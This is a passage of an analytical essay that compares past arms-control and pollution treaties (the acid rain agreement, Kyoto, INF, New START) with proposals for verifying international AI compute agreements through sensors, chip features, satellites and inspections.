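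Still, the Government of Canada's *Canada-United States Air Quality Agreement* reports that SO2 emissions fell by 78 percent in Canada and 92 percent in the United States from 1990 to 2020, and that both countries continue to meet their commitments. A joint review published by the EPA (2024) recommends updating the agreement to deal with new problems.

The treaty's own enforcement probably doesn't explain this, because it has so little. The United States mostly promised Canada that American plants would do what Congress had already ordered, and the treaty requires monitoring only "to the extent required by section 412 of the Clean Air Act." If EPA's 2026 memorandum on islanded plants stands, it therefore also narrows the US obligation to Canada, whose remedy is to ask for consultations. Domestic law in each country holds the monitors to account. Neither government had much to gain from faking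 its figures either, since most of its pollution falls on its own lakes and forests, and each country measures the acid in its own rain.

### Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol limited greenhouse gas emissions for 37 industrialized countries and the European Community from 2008 through 2012 and let them trade permits. Expert teams reviewed each country's figures every year, which Breidenich and Bodansky call unusual in environmental law. Where figures were missing or badly calculated, the reviewers could substitute a cautious estimate, much as Part 75 does.

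On paper, a compliance committee's enforcement branch could impose real penalties. A country that exceeded its limit would lose 1.3 tons from its next period's allocation for every excess ton, and could no longer sell permits. The branch had some success with countries that wanted to stay in the market. In 2008 it found that Greece's system for estimating emissions fell short and suspended Greece from trading. Greece fixed the problem within the year.

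Canada had promised under the Kyoto Protocol to cut its emissions to 6 percent below their 1990 level, but they were well above that target. In December 2011 it gave notice that it was withdrawing. The environment minister, Peter Kent, said that meeting the target would mean sending C$14 billion abroad to buy permits. The withdrawal took effect a year later, before the final count of emissions for the period, so the penalty for missing the target never applied.

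Congress had set a similar penalty when it told EPA to deduct a plant's excess tons from its next year's allowances. But a plant owner can't withdraw from the Clean Air Act, whereas Canada withdrew from Kyoto even though it was a wealthy democracy on good terms with nearly every other member. A country that stayed could still hope to offset the penalty by negotiating a looser target, because Kyoto's deduction came out of a future period whose limits had not been agreed.

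### Missile plants and New START

Rivals have done better when the inspecting side brought its own instruments. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. It allowed American inspectors to live beside a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors to live beside one in Magna, Utah, for up to 13 years, checking around the clock what left the gates.

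The banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25 looked the same from the outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how experts developed a detector that told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off, without much disruption to the host. The measurement was crude, but it was enough to show whether a missile was banned, which was all the treaty required.

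The host owned the factory and the inspectors controlled the check, so this is nearly the reverse of a smokestack monitor. The method suits objects that have to leave through a gate, as AI chips do. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that very few companies can make these chips: TSMC produces almost all the advanced logic, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory. But inspectors at a gate can't see what a chip does after it leaves, and most of the gates are in Taiwan and South Korea, outside the territory of either main rival.

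American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk under a later treaty, START I, until it expired in December 2009. The next treaty, New START, dropped the gate monitoring and relied on declarations, satellites and short visits. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026), each could make up to 18 inspections a year. They also exchanged data twice a year and shared telemetry from up to five missile tests a year, but each side chose which of its own tests to share.

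This system broke down in stages. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). EPA's emergency rule for late monitor tests that year was temporary, and the tests resumed because EPA could require them. In August 2022 Russia closed its sites to inspectors. Moscow's position, according to *FACTBOX* from the Russian state news agency TASS, was that Western sanctions had grounded its inspectors' aircraft, complicated their visas and blocked payments, so only the Americans could have carried out inspections.

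In February 2023, President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the New START nuclear arms treaty, and Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Russia halted the required data exchanges. Washington used the retaliation available to it and withheld its own data, which left both sides with less information.

The United States and Russia had also been arguing about which weapons counted under the treaty. The United States had converted some launchers and bombers so that they could no longer carry nuclear weapons and stopped counting them. According to Sputnik's *The New START Treaty* (2026), also Russian state media, Russia disagreed about 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 bombers, among others, and said the United States was 101 over the limit. The treaty had a joint commission for such disputes but no judge. The American complaints were just as broad, and President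 Trump has said that the treaty was being "grossly violated."

New START expired on February 5, 2026. CBS News' *Russia says again that it will stick to limits on nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament Russia would keep to the old limits only as long as the United States did. On November 19, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping signed a declaration in Shenzhen promising talks on nuclear risks. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that all three could one day voluntarily accept the limit of 700 missiles and bombers, but warns that without formal verification the deal could become unstable.

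There is some evidence that restraint can continue without reports. For three years after the data stopped, both countries said they were still observing the limits, and each could use satellites to count the other's silos and submarines. But if satellites can provide the reassurance, the operator's own records added little. Satellites can't detect chip-hours, so a compute treaty would depend much more on those records.

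### Sensors that neither side can alter

Proposals for AI treaties borrow more from the inspections at Votkinsk than from EPA's emissions monitoring. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six largely separate ways to check how a country uses thousands of AI chips. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spies.

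A tap or sensor works only if both countries trust it. They could build ten identical devices, let B take apart four chosen at random, and install one of the remaining six. If A had doctored one device, it would have a one in ten chance of ending up in the data center. If A had doctored five, B would find at least one 98 percent of the time, assuming its engineers recognized the tampering.

The device would then sign its data, using a secret key to attach a code to each reading and its time. The key would be sealed in a case that shows damage if anyone opens it. Both countries would hold a matching public key that lets them check the code but not produce one. Country A could read everything that leaves its data center and look for leaked secrets, and Country B could tell if A had altered a reading. American engineers worked on this problem decades ago for instruments to check compliance with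 nuclear treaties. One of them, Gustavus Simmons, showed in the 1980s that a signature can itself carry a hidden message, so A would have to inspect the signing method as well as the readings.

A signature proves which device produced a reading and when, but not that the device saw everything. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses part of this problem with a gateway that all traffic in and out of a data center would pass through. The gateway would record a timestamp and a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. If B later asked, the operator would have to show that the jobs it declared produced exactly that traffic. The design is still schematic, and it would provide evidence of what the chips did, not whether the jobs were allowed.

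Features built into the chips would be harder to bypass. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Nvidia's H100 chip already has secret keys fused into it at the factory and can produce a signed report on the software that controls it. The paper judges that using this for governance still requires research and development. It also assumes that everyone trusts the manufacturer. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe problems with this approach, and Chinese officials have reason to worry about keys that an American company installed.

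Baker and colleagues found plausible ways around every obstacle they identified, but they warn that states will probably be able to circumvent the technical methods until much more research is done. Many of the devices don't exist yet or haven't faced a serious attempt to defeat them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) reach a similar view of the ideal tools and argue that physical inspections can often take their place. That is reasonable engineering advice, but inspections depend on access, which Russia withdrew.

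### Agreed defaults for silence

Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could presume that a country which refuses to cooperate has broken the rules, as the nuclear non-proliferation system does, and could also make the refusal itself a violation. Such a clause would make B's hardest decision in the game easier, because B would no longer have to prove what happened during the gap, but A would still have to accept the verdict.

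Koopmanschap and Barten describe a default that needs less cooperation after verification fails. If inspectors can't verify what a group of chips is doing, the operator switches the chips off, and the inspectors confirm that they stay off. A power plant can't easily shut down when a monitor fails, because people need the electricity, but most training runs can wait.

Under this rule, the 48-hour failure at the imaginary data center would cost its operator $960,000 if a chip rents for $2 an hour. An honest operator would find that painful but bearable, and a cheater would lose the use of the chips as well as the money. The rule works only while inspectors are in the building or a trusted switch controls the power. If A expels the inspectors and keeps the chips running, B can again only guess what A is doing.

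### Looking for what nobody declared

Outside cross-checks don't need A's permission, but their reach is limited. Koopmanschap and Barten examined what satellites could detect at sites of different sizes, measured in H100-equivalent chips. The last column shows how long the chips would take, at the speed assumed earlier for the imaginary site, to perform 10²⁴ operations, the threshold of the strictest training ban among the eight proposals they compared.

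| Chips | Power | What a satellite would see | Time to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment far too large for the building | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hotel or hospital | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | 290 days |

In one test, software that looked for data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A country could therefore break the strictest proposed limit within a month at a site that satellites would probably miss. The same proposal would monitor any group of more than 16 H100 chips, a threshold several hundred times smaller than the sites satellites can reliably find.

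The 10,000-chip figure is based on one open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies can presumably do better. But it assumes that nobody is trying to hide chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips when a government is trying to hide them.

The other approach is to count chips. By one estimate, companies have produced 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and researchers can trace 15.7 million to an owner. Much of the rest probably belongs to known companies too, but Koopmanschap and Barten think on the order of a million could remain unaccounted for. Running that many in one place would take about a gigawatt, which is very hard to conceal, though spreading them over a hundred sites would make them easier to hide.

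Insiders might fill part of the gap, as they did at Berkshire. Erben and colleagues include whistleblower protection among the ways to find undeclared training runs. Baker and colleagues consider such programs relatively ready to use, but their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. Wood Group could report its client to EPA and end up with a civil settlement, but a Chinese or American engineer who reported a secret military project to the other side could face decades in prison.

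### Inspections on suspicion

Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include challenge inspections, which one side can demand when something looks wrong. EPA already picks plants for audits partly from oddities in their data. Between rival states, an odd reading could give one side a reason to request an inspection without revealing a spy.

False alarms could use up B's inspections. If each country declares 1,000 sites and the screening software wrongly flags 2 percent of them a year, B has 20 false alarms, more than New START's annual quota of 18 inspections. A could also create harmless anomalies on purpose to exhaust B's quota. A larger quota would help, but it would expose more of A's secrets and cost more, which in Gan's model shortens the agreement. B could rule out some false alarms by first checking odd readings remotely, as EPA does when it calls a plant,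 but it would be relying on A's staff for the answers.

A state can also stall inspectors. A power plant keeps its daily gas readings and maintenance logs for inspectors, but a data center can delete a job in seconds, while negotiating a visit takes days. Inspectors would need a signed record made before any alarm, or a permanent office on the site, like the one US inspectors had at the Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk. Nobody has tested either arrangement at a working AI data center against a government determined to cheat. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement and what either would do after catching the other cheating.
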